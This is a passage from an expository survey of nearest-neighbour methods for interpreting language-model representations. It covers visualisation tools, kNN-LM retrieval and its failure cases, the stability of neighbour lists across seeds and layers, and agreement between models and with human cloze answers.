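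*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is a tool that searches with part of the hidden-state vector. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool selects the coordinates whose values stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches a large data set for stretches of text with a similar pattern, and shows them with annotations such as part of speech. A user who suspects that certain coordinates stay high inside noun phrases can check whether the matches are noun phrases, and drop or refine the idea if they aren't. Searching by a few coordinates can reveal a property that would hardly affect similarity over the whole vector. But the user chooses the phrase and the threshold, and can keep adjusting both until the matches look convincing.

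*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), the next tool from much the same team, compares whole vectors. It works on translation networks, which have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. For any vector in either part, the tool lists the twenty closest vectors from the training data.

Their main example is a German sentence about long journeys that begin "wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" (when it gets dark in the streets). The network wrote "when it gets to the streets", leaving out "dark". The nearest neighbours of the encoder's vector for "dunkel" were mostly other uses of the same word, so the encoder had apparently handled it correctly. The decoder's vectors at "gets" and "streets" were close together and shared neighbours, even though one word is a verb and the other a noun. When the user moved the highlight one word to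 the right in each neighbouring passage, it landed on words such as "dark", "darker" and "darkness". The two vectors were similar because "dark" could have followed either word, as in "when it gets dark in the streets" or "when it gets to the streets turning dark".

The error arose later, in the search procedure, which keeps only a few partial translations at a time. After "gets", the network gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark", and the search never considered "dark". When the user forced "dark" there, the network produced the correct translation. This intervention is much stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the neighbour lists, which had only made the encoder and the decoder less likely causes.

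### One sentence and one book

exBERT, the tool behind the masked "escape" example, extended the method to transformers. Hoover and colleagues labelled the words of *The Wizard of Oz* with their parts of speech, their grammatical relations and, for names, the kind of name. They left out BERT's special marker tokens, so that every match would be a word or word fragment that a reader can interpret. For each list of 50 matches, the tool draws one histogram of the matched words' labels and another for the words to which the matched words attend most.

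For the masked verb, the first histogram changes from punctuation and determiners at layer 1 to mostly verbs at layer 6. At layer 1 the masked position attends mainly to itself, so its vector contains little information from the rest of the sentence. The verbs at layer 6 are notable because the query came from a masked position and the stored vectors came from visible words. Each visible verb starts with its own entry from the lookup table, while all masked positions start with the same one. For verbs to become the closest matches, what BERT had inferred from the surrounding words had to outweigh that difference.

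exBERT can also search by attention head, which shows what the heads add to the residual stream separately from what is already there. BERT's base version has 12 heads in each layer. Hoover and colleagues rescale each head's output and join the 12 outputs end to end into one long vector, which they compare with the vectors for the book's words. To search with only some of the heads, they set the others to zero in the query.

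At layer 5, where the ordinary search still gave a mixed list, the search by heads returned mostly verbs. The heads were apparently supplying information about the missing verb before that information dominated the running total. In 18 of the 50 matches, the word that drew the most attention was a direct object, just as "din" is the direct object of "escape" in the query sentence. No single head produced this pattern. A search using the six heads that attended most to "din" mostly found objects of prepositions, but a search using only heads 6 and 9 found direct objects, along with some determiners.

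Hoover and colleagues don't give the base rate needed to interpret the figure of 18 out of 50. Direct objects make up perhaps one word in twenty of English prose, so 50 random words would include two or three. That baseline may be too low, because the matches were mostly verbs, and verbs may often attend to their objects at this layer whatever the query. A better one would be the share of all verbs in the book whose most attended word is a direct object. The pair of heads is even weaker evidence, because twelve heads can form 66 pairs and 4,095 combinations in all, so someone who tries several on one sentence has a fair chance of finding one that fits.

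In this sentence, BERT's vector for a missing verb came to resemble its vectors for visible verbs around the middle of the network. This shows that the effect occurs, but other sentences might need fewer or more layers, so it doesn't establish that BERT generally recognises verbs at layer 6. A single novel has enough verbs and prepositions to show grouping by grammar, but it can't show much about grouping by topic, because 50 passages drawn at random from a book about Oz would all be about Oz too.

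The choice of book also limits which categories a reader can discover. In *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*, Berger (2020) sorted BERT's vectors into 50 clusters without labels and tested the approach on a book about Scottish cathedrals and abbeys. Three graduate students who explored the clusters found groups for adjectives, nouns and dates, but also for religion and parts of buildings. A search of *The Wizard of Oz* would be unlikely to turn up a group for parts of buildings.

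### Neighbour scores for six models

Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues (2022), in *LMFingerprints*, averaged scores across many neighbour lists instead of reading lists individually. They ran 800 sentences, mostly from news, through six 12-layer transformers, which gave about 12,000 tokens per model. For each token, they took the ten nearest neighbours at every layer, excluding other occurrences of the same word because these would have filled the lists. They then scored what the neighbours had in common with the query token.

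The scores for BERT peak at different depths.

| What the neighbours share with the query | Layers with the highest scores in BERT |
|---|---|
| Position in the sentence | 1 and 2 |
| Similar spelling, such as "drive" and "driver" | early |
| Related meaning in WordNet | early |
| Part of speech | 3 and 4 |
| Part of speech of the adjacent words | 6 to 9 |
| The sentence itself | upper |

Most of this agrees with earlier work that used probes. One probing study had found part of speech most accessible in BERT's early layers and another in the middle ones, and the neighbour scores fit the early layers better. Verbs came to dominate the masked verb's neighbours only at layer 6, but this doesn't conflict with that result. A visible word often reveals its part of speech by itself, whereas BERT has to work out a masked word's part of speech from the rest of the sentence.

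A word's neighbours do not always become closer to it in meaning in higher layers. In BERT's layer 11, the neighbours of function words such as "a" are often nouns and verbs from the same sentence. A reader who searched with "a" might therefore conclude that the layer groups text by topic, but the neighbours of years are other numbers in nearly every layer.

The main display ranks the layers for each score, so it shows where a property is strongest but not how strong it is. A property could peak at layer 3 and still affect only a few neighbours. Comparing layers is still sound because every layer has the same 800 sentences and so the same base rates.

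Neighbour lists also differ between models. In "New York city", the neighbours of "York" in BERT include "New" and "city", while in GPT-2 they include "Jersey", "Angeles" and "Francisco". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it cannot use "city" when it represents "York". These three words are all the second words of American place names, and similar words can follow them. The list could therefore reflect similar meanings or similar next words.

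### A language model that predicts from its neighbours

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used neighbour lists to make predictions. Their nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, adds a search to a language model without further training. This tests the neighbours without relying on anyone's reading of the passages, because neighbours that resemble the query in the wrong way make the predictions worse.

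The method first runs the language model over a text collection and stores a pair for every token. The pair consists of f(c), the model's vector for the preceding text c, and w, the word that came next. To predict the word after a new text x, the method computes f(x) and retrieves the k closest stored vectors, with k = 1,024 in the main experiments. Each neighbour then counts towards its own next word, with a weight that falls as its distance grows:

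p_kNN(y | x) = Σ exp(−d_i) over neighbours followed by y / Σ exp(−d_i) over all neighbours

where d_i is the squared distance between f(x) and neighbour i, that is, the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. A word that follows none of the neighbours gets a probability of zero. The final step mixes this distribution with the model's ordinary prediction:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

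The best λ on Wikipedia text was 0.25, so the neighbours supplied a quarter of the final probability.

In one example, the query comes from an article on a rugby team that toured with players from New Zealand in the nineteenth century. It ends in "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The model alone gives this word a probability of 0.124. The closest neighbour, a passage about the same tour, ends in "a lasting impact on the" and continues with "development". The next closest, about another rugby club, ends in "a big impact on the" and continues with "district". Their weights are 0.998 and about 0.0001, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 9 in squared distance. The mixture gives "development" a probability of 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124, or about 0.34.

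Khandelwal and colleagues measured the overall effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability of the correct next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Text the model predicted | Model trained on | Collection searched | Perplexity without search | Perplexity with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
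| Wikipedia (WikiText-103) | its training part, 103 million tokens | the same text | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | books | the same text | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia (a larger set) | 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Books | Wikipedia | books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

The first row is hard to compare with the others because the tokenizers differ, but the comparison within each row is fair. In the third row, a model trained on all 3 billion tokens reached only 15.17, so searching the extra text worked better than training on it. In the first two rows, the search covered only text the model had already seen in training, which makes the improvement harder to explain.

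### Why the search helps

Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether memorisation explains the improvement from the search, since the stored pairs are an exact copy of the training text. They trained a second model until it predicted every word of that text perfectly. Mixing its predictions with the original model's lowered perplexity on held-out text by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the search. Mixing in a model built from counts of short word sequences lowered it by only 0.2, so the vectors evidently match contexts on more than a few identical words.

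Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found that much of the improvement from nearest-neighbour language models doesn't depend on retrieval. The ordinary prediction uses the vector after the last layer's MLP, but the search uses the vector between that layer's attention heads and its MLP. The researchers removed the stored pairs and trained a small second predictor on the vector before the MLP. Mixing its predictions with the ordinary ones recovered about 55% of the improvement.

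More surprisingly, the errors of approximate search also improved prediction. Perplexity was 19.17 with approximate neighbours and distances, and 19.74 with exact search. Xu and colleagues suspect that exact search fits the quirks of the training text too closely. The most accurate neighbour list therefore isn't always the best for prediction, though it is still the right one for someone reading the lists.

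Copied text accounts for a large part of the gain from search on Wikipedia. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, removed every stored context that shared a sequence of eight or more words with the test text. On WikiText-103, perplexity rose from 16.12 to 18.05, compared with 18.65 without search, so about three quarters of the improvement disappeared. Encyclopedia articles repeat each other far more than novels do, and on a collection of old books perplexity rose only from 43.93 to 44.97, compared with 50.95 without search.

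This result is compatible with the 55% of the gain that Xu and colleagues recovered without any retrieval. Their figure measures how much of the gain another method can achieve, while this one measures how much is lost when the copied text is removed, so the two need not add up to 100%. The models also differed.

The neighbours that remain in the books are more informative than near-copies. For a sentence about theatres "thronged from pit to gallery", the closest match describes a theatre "crowded from pit to dome". The sixth-closest describes a storm of feeling that swept "from stall to gallery". These contexts share a turn of phrase and need the same kind of word at the end.

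### Where it fails

Average perplexity can improve even when predictions get worse for most tokens. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, compared predictions token by token on WikiText-103. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases and lowered it in the rest. The average still improved because the gains in that 42% were large. Fewer than 40% of adjectives benefited, even though Drozdov and colleagues had measured a 16% reduction in average perplexity for adjectives.

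The search also did little to improve text generated by a model. Three experienced readers each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the ones written without the search 51% of the time. As the generated text grew longer, the variety of the neighbours' next words grew faster than that of the model's own predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the queries drift away from the human-written text in the collection, so the neighbours become less reliable.

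Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, repeated the experiments with larger models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They searched either a collection of up to 610 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, news and reviews, or one of 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. Each collection lowered perplexity on text of its own kind and raised it on the other kind. When they dropped test documents that shared eight-word sequences with the collection, the gains on Wikipedia shrank, and for Mistral the search made predictions slightly worse.

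Performance usually improved slightly on tasks that a model can solve by recognising familiar patterns, such as judging whether a review is positive, but mostly got worse on reasoning tasks. With the general collection, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 41.8% to 38.3% on hard science questions and from 14.8% to 12.1% on school mathematics problems. Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics problems hardly changed because its settings gave the neighbours very little influence.

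Poor retrieval explains only part of this. Geng and colleagues added the test questions and answers to the collection, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3's score on a set of real search-engine questions rose from 23.6 to 46.4, still less than half the maximum, because other neighbours could outweigh the correct one.

In an example from Geng and colleagues, a model asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK correctly answered Tesco on its own, but answered Asda when it used the search. One retrieved passage broke off after "Supermarket giant", just before "Asda", and another stopped just before "Tesco". Both names fit the place in the sentence, and the vectors didn't distinguish the largest chain from other large ones. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to the syntax of a question but not to its meaning.

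In a second case, the model had to count the musical instruments in a list of violins, trombones, a flute and trumpets. It gave the correct answer, 11, without the search. The neighbours included two passages about the best order for a series of tasks, both cut off after "with a total completion time of", and one about passwords. None mentions music. They were neighbours because the next word in each is a number.

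### Grouping by likely continuation

The number passages and the "dark" neighbours in the translation example have the same explanation, and it follows from how a language model makes its predictions. A typical model computes the probability of each possible next word y from its final vector h:

p(y | x) = exp(w_y · h) / Σ exp(w_y′ · h)

Here w_y is the output vector the model learns for the word y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training raises w_y · h for the word that came next. This moves contexts with the same next word towards the same output vector, and so towards each other. Skip-gram does much the same with words that share contexts.

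The link is even tighter when two contexts lead to exactly the same prediction. If their final vectors h₁ and h₂ give every word the same probability, then w_y · h₁ and w_y · h₂ can differ only by a constant that is the same for all y. The model that Xu and colleagues studied has about 33,000 vocabulary items and 1,024 coordinates, which gives about 33,000 equations for 1,025 unknowns: the 1,024 coordinates of h₁ − h₂ and the constant. Unless the output vectors w_y are arranged in a very unusual way, the only solution is h₁ = h₂. Contexts with merely similar predictions need not have equally close final vectors, but the final vector can carry little information that doesn't affect the prediction.

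Readers can easily mistake similar next-word predictions for a shared topic. A prediction assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and after "the" in an article about fungi, words like "cap" and "spores" are more likely than in a match report. Contexts with similar predictions will therefore often come from texts on the same subject. Readers can also mistake similar predictions for shared syntax, because after a preposition the likely words are determiners and nouns, whatever the subject.

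In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, the query describes a mushroom and breaks off after "In age, it", just before "develops". The four neighbours they list all describe fungi and stop after "it". Their next words are "develops", "generally", "has" and "can". A reader could label this list as topic, syntax or continuation, because it fits all three.

Other lists separate the possibilities better. A passage about Anzac Day, when Australia and New Zealand commemorate their war dead, stops just before "honour". Its closest neighbour is nearly a copy. The second closest is about thousands of people who gather at a man's home in Memphis on the anniversary of his death, and stops just before "celebrate". In both texts, a crowd travels somewhere to mark an event and the next word is a verb for what they do there, although the topics have little in common.

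The effect probably depends on where in the last layer the vector comes from. Khandelwal and colleagues tested vectors from several places on the WikiText-103 validation text, where the model alone had a perplexity of 17.96. Retrieval with the vector just before the final MLP lowered it to 16.06, but retrieval with the model's output vector lowered it only to 17.07. They suggest that the MLP deals more with the prediction, while the attention heads do more to represent the input. This fits the equations above, because neighbours of the output vector mostly repeat what the model already predicts, so they add less. A list taken just before the MLP may be somewhat better evidence about the input, although the failures in reasoning tasks involved vectors from the same point.

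BERT is trained to fill gaps, so the relevant prediction at a masked position is the missing word. In that sense, the verbs near the masked "escape" are neighbours because of the words likely to fill the gap. Vectors from the middle layers of any transformer are further from the prediction, so the argument from the output equation doesn't apply to them directly.

In models that read from left to right, a researcher can use the stored next words to limit the search to contexts that continue with the same word as the query. If passages on the query's topic still come first more often than their base rate, the vectors carry some topical similarity beyond that one word. The rest of the predicted distribution may still account for this similarity, since two texts about fungi make many of the same words likely.

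## How far two neighbour lists agree, 2018 to 2026

A change of layer, model or training run can change a neighbour list, and nobody can compare thousands of lists by eye. Researchers therefore count the items that two lists have in common. Let N_A(w) be the k nearest neighbours of the query w in one set of vectors, and N_B(w) its k nearest neighbours in another. The neighbour overlap is

overlap(w) = |N_A(w) ∩ N_B(w)| / k

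where the numerator is the number of items in both lists. For example, Levy and Goldberg's lists of five neighbours for "Hogwarts", one from a window of 2 and one from dependency contexts, have two names in common, sunnydale and collinwood. The overlap is therefore 2/5, or 40%. Studies usually report the average over many queries.

Overlap can be measured even between models whose vectors can't be compared directly. The 200th coordinate in one model has no relation to the 200th in another, and the vectors may differ in length. But the neighbour lists contain words or passages drawn from the same set for both models, so the lists can be compared.

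Two unrelated lists also overlap a little by chance. In a collection of n items, n − 1 could be neighbours of the query, and k of them are in list B. Each item in list A therefore has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being in list B. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is also the expected overlap. For lists of ten from 10,000 words, it is 0.1%. The expected overlap grows with k, and Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021) point out in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* that the overlap is always 100% if k covers the whole vocabulary.

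Some studies use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared items by the number of different items across both lists, instead of by k. The Hogwarts lists contain eight different names, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/8, or 25%. Percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Two training runs on the same text

Word2vec starts from random vectors and draws random word pairs during training. The random seed, a number that determines these choices, can therefore affect the result even if the text and other settings stay the same. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) trained word2vec three times on arts articles from *The New York Times*, changing only the random initialisation.

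| Run | Ten nearest neighbours of "international" |
|---|---|
| 1 | metropolitan, national, egyptian, rhode, society, debut, folk, reinstallation, chairwoman, philadelphia |
| 2 | ballet, metropolitan, bard, chicago, national, state, exhibitions, society, whitney, rhode |
| 3 | national, ballet, metropolitan, institute, glimmerglass, egyptian, intensive, jazz, state, exhibitions |

Of the ten words in each list, runs 1 and 2 share four, runs 1 and 3 share three, and runs 2 and 3 share five, so the average overlap is 40%. That is about 400 times the chance level for this vocabulary, so the three runs learned much of the same information. Yet changing the seed still changes six of the ten words in a list on average.

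However, the replacements are often the same kind of word. All three lists include words from the names of arts organisations, such as the Whitney Museum and the Glimmerglass opera festival. Overlap counts only identical items, so it falls when "glimmerglass" replaces "whitney", even though a reader might describe the two lists in the same way.

To find out what makes a word's neighbours stable, Wendlandt and colleagues compared the neighbour lists of 2,521 words across three methods and seven text collections. Their regression predicted the overlap between lists from properties of the word, the texts and the methods, and explained about 30% of the variation.

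The kind of text mattered a good deal, with higher overlap when both sets of vectors came from the same kind. Overlap also varied by part of speech, averaging 47% for numerals, 30% for nouns and 22% for punctuation marks. Words that first appeared late in the training text were less stable, which makes sense for word2vec because it processes the text in order. But the regression still explained 29% of the variation without this factor, so the factor added little.

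Word frequency contributed almost nothing to the regression, although rare words were less stable in a separate plot. Words of medium frequency ranged from very stable to very unstable, so a researcher can't assume that a fairly common query word has a reliable list.

Borah and colleagues trained fastText, word2vec and GloVe on four collections of 40 to 50 million words each. After 30 passes through the text, neighbour lists from runs with different seeds overlapped by about 90% for fastText and by less than 60% for word2vec and GloVe. GloVe, which learns from a table of word counts, had been the most stable method in the 2018 study. The number of passes may partly explain the difference, because GloVe's overlap in the later study rose up to five passes and then fell.

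FastText builds a word's vector partly from vectors for fragments of its spelling. Spelling is the same in every run, which probably helps keep the neighbours the same. If so, the high overlap doesn't show that fastText's neighbours are more informative about meaning.

Instability can change a study's conclusions. Borah and colleagues ran a standard bias test on three sets of vectors per method. One version of the test measures whether male names are closer than female names to words for mathematics, relative to words for the arts. With word2vec, this version gave scores of 0.25 in one run and 0.49 in another. A similar test of attitudes to young and old people gave scores from −0.04 to 0.06, so even the direction of the bias depended on the seed.

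The choice of training text also affects which neighbours a word has. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, trained three GloVe models on different samples of English Wikipedia and compared their neighbours for "rock". Six words, including "punk" and "indie", were in all three lists, and the average overlap was 67%. But "climbing" was in only two lists and "sedimentary" in only one. Someone who read only the first list would conclude that the vector represents "rock" only as a kind of music.

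Burdick and colleagues found that, in the 26 languages for which they had both Wikipedia and the Bible, a new random seed changed a word's neighbours about as much as a new sample of the same text. Switching from Wikipedia to the Bible often changed them more. Languages that use many prefixes and suffixes tended to have less stable neighbours, perhaps because they split a word's occurrences among many forms, leaving fewer examples of each.

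Comparing training windows requires a second run with the same window and a different seed, to show how much of the difference comes from the seed. Lebret and Collobert's lists for "Baikal" don't need a second run, because they come from counts, and counting the same text twice gives the same table. For CBOW, the version of word2vec that Borah and colleagues used, the overlap between lists from different seeds fell as the window grew.

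Some newer methods aim to avoid the instability. In *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024) build a network of words that occur together, divide it into communities, and represent each word by its links to each community. They report that the resulting vectors are stable across runs.

### Pretrained models

Most people who study transformers download a model someone else has trained. Its weights are fixed, so the same text produces the same vectors every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Two researchers who use the same model, layer, collection and search method will get the same neighbour list.

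When two researchers get similar neighbour lists from the same trained model, their agreement doesn't show how much the lists depend on random choices made in training. If the developer trained the model again with another seed, the new model might predict text equally well but give different neighbours. A finding such as "the closest passages to this one are all court cases" could then be true of the original model but not of others with the same architecture and training text.

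Nobody can check whether most large models would produce the same neighbour lists if trained from a different random seed, because developers rarely pay to train one twice. The check is feasible for small models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied attention heads that help to resolve ambiguous words, and tested whether its findings held across nine versions of Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, trained from different seeds. Neighbour lists could be compared directly across the same nine models, but even a high overlap wouldn't establish that the lists would also agree for a model a thousand times as large.

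### Changes between layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied how the neighbours change with depth. They used five 32-layer models, including Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. They took 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection, and stored the last token's vector at every layer.

They tried neighbour overlap but could not interpret the results, so they relied on a related measure called information imbalance. For each sequence, it takes the single nearest neighbour at layer A and looks up its rank at layer B, where rank 1 is the closest:

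Δ(A → B) = 2 × (average rank at layer B) / N

Here N is the number of sequences. Δ is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours stay the same, and about 1 if the two layers are unrelated, because the average rank is then about N/2. Unlike overlap, Δ can differ between the two directions, because layer A may predict the neighbours at layer B better than layer B predicts those at layer A.

Two neighbour lists can look different even when Δ is low. Cheng and colleagues count values up to 0.1 as low, and they used batches of 10,000 sequences. At that batch size, a Δ of 0.1 means that nearest neighbours from one layer have an average rank of 500 at the other, so many of them could be missing from the other layer's top ten. This may be one reason the two measures gave different results.

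Their other main measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary locally. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper have three coordinates, but an intrinsic dimension of 2. Cheng and colleagues estimate it from the distances to neighbours. If points fill d dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. To include twice as many neighbours, one has to go further out by a factor of

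r_2k / r_k ≈ 2^(1/d)

where r_k is the distance to the k-th neighbour. The factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The researchers measured this ratio around every sequence, often with k at about 32, and found the d that fitted best. It was in the tens at most layers, although the vectors have 4,096 coordinates.

In all five models the intrinsic dimension rose to a peak and then fell. The peak mostly lay between layer 6 or 7 and layer 20, but in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Sequences that were nearest neighbours at the peak tended to be far apart at the first layer, so the grouping had changed substantially between the two.

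Around the peak, probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length and the words in it, and came close to their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and words that make no sense in the sentence. The neighbours there probably share more grammar and meaning and less surface form, but the probes don't test this directly.

As a control, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting out the sequences, which preserved word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning. On shuffled text, the intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. On normal text, the peak grew as Pythia was trained. Both results suggest that the peak comes from what a model has learned about coherent text. The peak seems to depend only weakly on the amount of text, since sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT.

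### Agreement between models

At the peak, different models also had similar neighbours. When Cheng and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of another, the low values of Δ were mostly between layers at the two models' peaks, though some occurred elsewhere. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, which had the highest intrinsic dimensions, predicted neighbours in other models better than those models' neighbours predicted theirs.

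The shuffled-text control doesn't explain this agreement, because it concerns intrinsic dimension. The corresponding test would compare two models' neighbour lists on shuffled text. If the lists still agreed, the models might just be grouping sequences by individual words, which wouldn't require any grammar.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the neighbour overlap between two generative language models often peaks in later layers. When a generative model is compared with one trained to produce vectors for whole texts, the overlap is mainly in the early and middle layers of both models.

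Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families using 1,456 words. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They measured how similar these directions were for every pair of words in each model, then compared those similarities between models on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means proportional. Agreement rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the word labels. The models' output vectors for the words, which are the same whatever the input, scored 0.64 on their own.

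The studies used different texts and measures, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Models may also agree in the middle layers because they analyse the input in similar ways, and near the output simply because any two good language models predict similar next words.

Searching for the layers that agree best also inflates the result. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be partly luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling which vector belongs to which text in one model, searching all the layer pairs again, and repeating this many times. They count only the amount by which the original score exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

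Earlier work claimed that language models and image models become more alike as they grow. After the correction, this trend largely disappeared for measures that use all pairwise similarities. Neighbour lists still agreed significantly, but the distances to the neighbours did not become more alike. Different models thus seem to agree more on which items are close than on how close they are.

Agreement also depends on how many items there are to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison between image and language models with about a million items instead of 1,024. In the small collection, better language models had agreed more with the image model, but this trend was much weaker in the large one. If a small collection has only two pictures of dogs, each may be the other's nearest neighbour in every model. With thousands of dog pictures, the models would have to agree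 on much finer details to pick the same neighbour. This dependence is one reason *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) prefers information imbalance to overlap.

### Comparison with a model's answers and with people

*From Associations to Activations* compared the hidden representations of eight language models with the same models' answers in word-association tasks. In the forced-choice task, a model received a noun and 16 candidates and chose the two most closely related to that noun. Each noun took 313 rounds, in which each of the other 4,999 nouns appeared once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model named any five related words, 126 times for each noun.

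Two nouns count as neighbours in these data if the model gave similar answers for both. The study compared the resulting lists with the neighbours of the nouns' hidden representations. For reference, it also used two older kinds of word vector and an average over the other seven language models. The last column below corrects for chance agreement, which is 4% for lists of 200, in the same way that the medical example corrected for base rates.

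| Source of the other list | Overlap, k = 5 | Overlap, k = 200 | k = 200, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other seven models | 51% | 56% | 54% |
| The model's own forced choices | 20% | 29% | 26% |
| fastText word vectors | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| BERT | 16% | 19% | 16% |

Free association matched best at k = 5, with an overlap of 18%. A model's hidden neighbours therefore resemble those of other models far more than they resemble the neighbours derived from its own answers. However, the answers are a noisy measure, because the forced-choice task included each pair of nouns only once per cue, and the free answers were spread over so many words that two nouns often had few in common. Even two repetitions of the same task would not agree perfectly, so the highest expected overlap is below 100%.

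The layer with the best agreement also depended on the text around the noun. When the noun was in a short prompt, its vectors matched the forced choices best at about 30% of the model's depth. Vectors averaged over 50 sentences from the web matched best at about 72%. The researchers suggest that the average mixes different senses and topics. This comparison used all pairwise similarities instead of neighbour lists.

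The answers in that study came from the models, but *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used answers from people. Jacobs and Grobol took 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". At least 100 people had supplied the next word for each sentence. They also collected the most likely next words from Pythia models of different sizes.

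To compare the answers, they made two vectors for each word. For the first, they added the word to every sentence that people had completed with it, ran these sentences through Pythia-2.8B, and averaged the word's last-layer vectors. They made the second in the same way from the sentences that a model had completed with the word. They then compared the 20 nearest neighbours of the two vectors.

The average Jaccard similarity was 48.7% for the model with 70 million parameters and 49.8% for the one with 2.8 billion, or about 13 shared words out of 20 in both cases. A fortyfold increase in size made almost no difference, although the small upward trend was statistically significant. With shorter lists, larger models did no better. However, the same study found that larger models were better at ranking people's answers by how common they were.

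The neighbours of "bee" alone could easily give a different impression, that the 2.8-billion-parameter model is clearly closer to people than the 160-million-parameter model. The list based on human answers begins with moth, mosquito, spider, bug and bird. The larger model's top five include four of these words, and the smaller model's include three.

Pythia-2.8B supplied all the vectors, including those for the smaller models' answers. The overlap therefore measures whether people and a small model use a word in sentences that Pythia-2.8B represents in similar ways, not whether the small model's own hidden representations resemble human ones. Because a word's vector always starts from the same entry in the embedding table, "bee" might have much the same neighbours whatever sentences it appears in. One could test how much of the 49% comes from this by placing each word in randomly chosen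 sentences and measuring the overlap again.

### Trivial reasons for agreement

Two lists can also agree because both follow the spelling of the query. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) examines the starting vectors of tokens, before any layer has added information from the context. In GPT-2 medium, the neighbours of "police" include "cops", "Officers" and "NYPD", and those of "Nissan" include "Toyota" and "Honda". The neighbours of "Z" include "ze", "zig" and "zipper", which have little in common except the first letter. The neighbours of the word fragment "oit" show no visible pattern.

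Lee and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension roughly separates these cases. They took 1,200 neighbours of each token and counted the fewest directions that account for 95% of the variation among them. The count was 577 for "police", 599 for "Nissan", 616 for "Z" and 635 for "oit", compared with about 605 for random vectors. These numbers are not comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, who defined intrinsic dimension differently. The sample of tokens is small, and Lee and colleagues judged by eye whether each token's neighbours formed a coherent group.

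Models from the same family often had similar intrinsic dimensions for the same tokens. In the Llama 3 family, most tokens also had a similar relation to their ten nearest neighbours in every model. This was true of tokens like "Z" as well as tokens like "police". An average overlap of 60% between two models could therefore come mostly from shared meanings or mostly from shared spelling.

Neighbour lists for longer texts can also agree for other simple reasons. If a collection contains two copies of the same news report, almost any method will make them neighbours. Two models may both group passages by length or by their last word. A few hubs, items that appear in very many neighbour lists, can also raise the overlap if both models share them.

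The shuffling test removes only chance agreement, so these effects remain. If two models both group texts by length, for example, their lists agree partly because of that shared tendency. A more useful comparison is a list made without any model, for example by ranking passages by how many words they share with the query. If that list overlaps with each model's list about as much as the models' lists overlap with each other, shared vocabulary may be enough to explain the agreement.

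## Separating short-range from long-range information inside one model, 2018 to 2025

Neighbour overlap can also compare two lists from a single model, each using vectors computed from a different amount of text. Researchers can change this amount in recurrent networks and transformers without retraining.

The simplest way to separate short-range from long-range information is to shorten the context. The researcher gives the model only the last five or fifty tokens of a text, takes the vector at the final token, and compares its nearest neighbours with those found when the model read the whole text. If the neighbours change, the missing text is the likely reason.

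A researcher can also average over a span. Suppose that each of n token vectors is the sum of a part s that the whole span shares and a part tᵢ that belongs to one token. The average is

s + (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

If the parts specific to each token are about equally long and unrelated to each other, their average over n tokens is 1/√n as long as one of them, or a tenth as long for 100 tokens. A search with the averaged vector therefore mostly compares what the tokens in each span have in common.

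The remaining method filters the sequence of vectors. A filter still returns one vector per token, but it removes either the part of each coordinate that changes quickly from token to token or the part that changes slowly. Neighbours based on the slow part should share properties that last for a whole text, and those based on the fast part should share properties of individual words.

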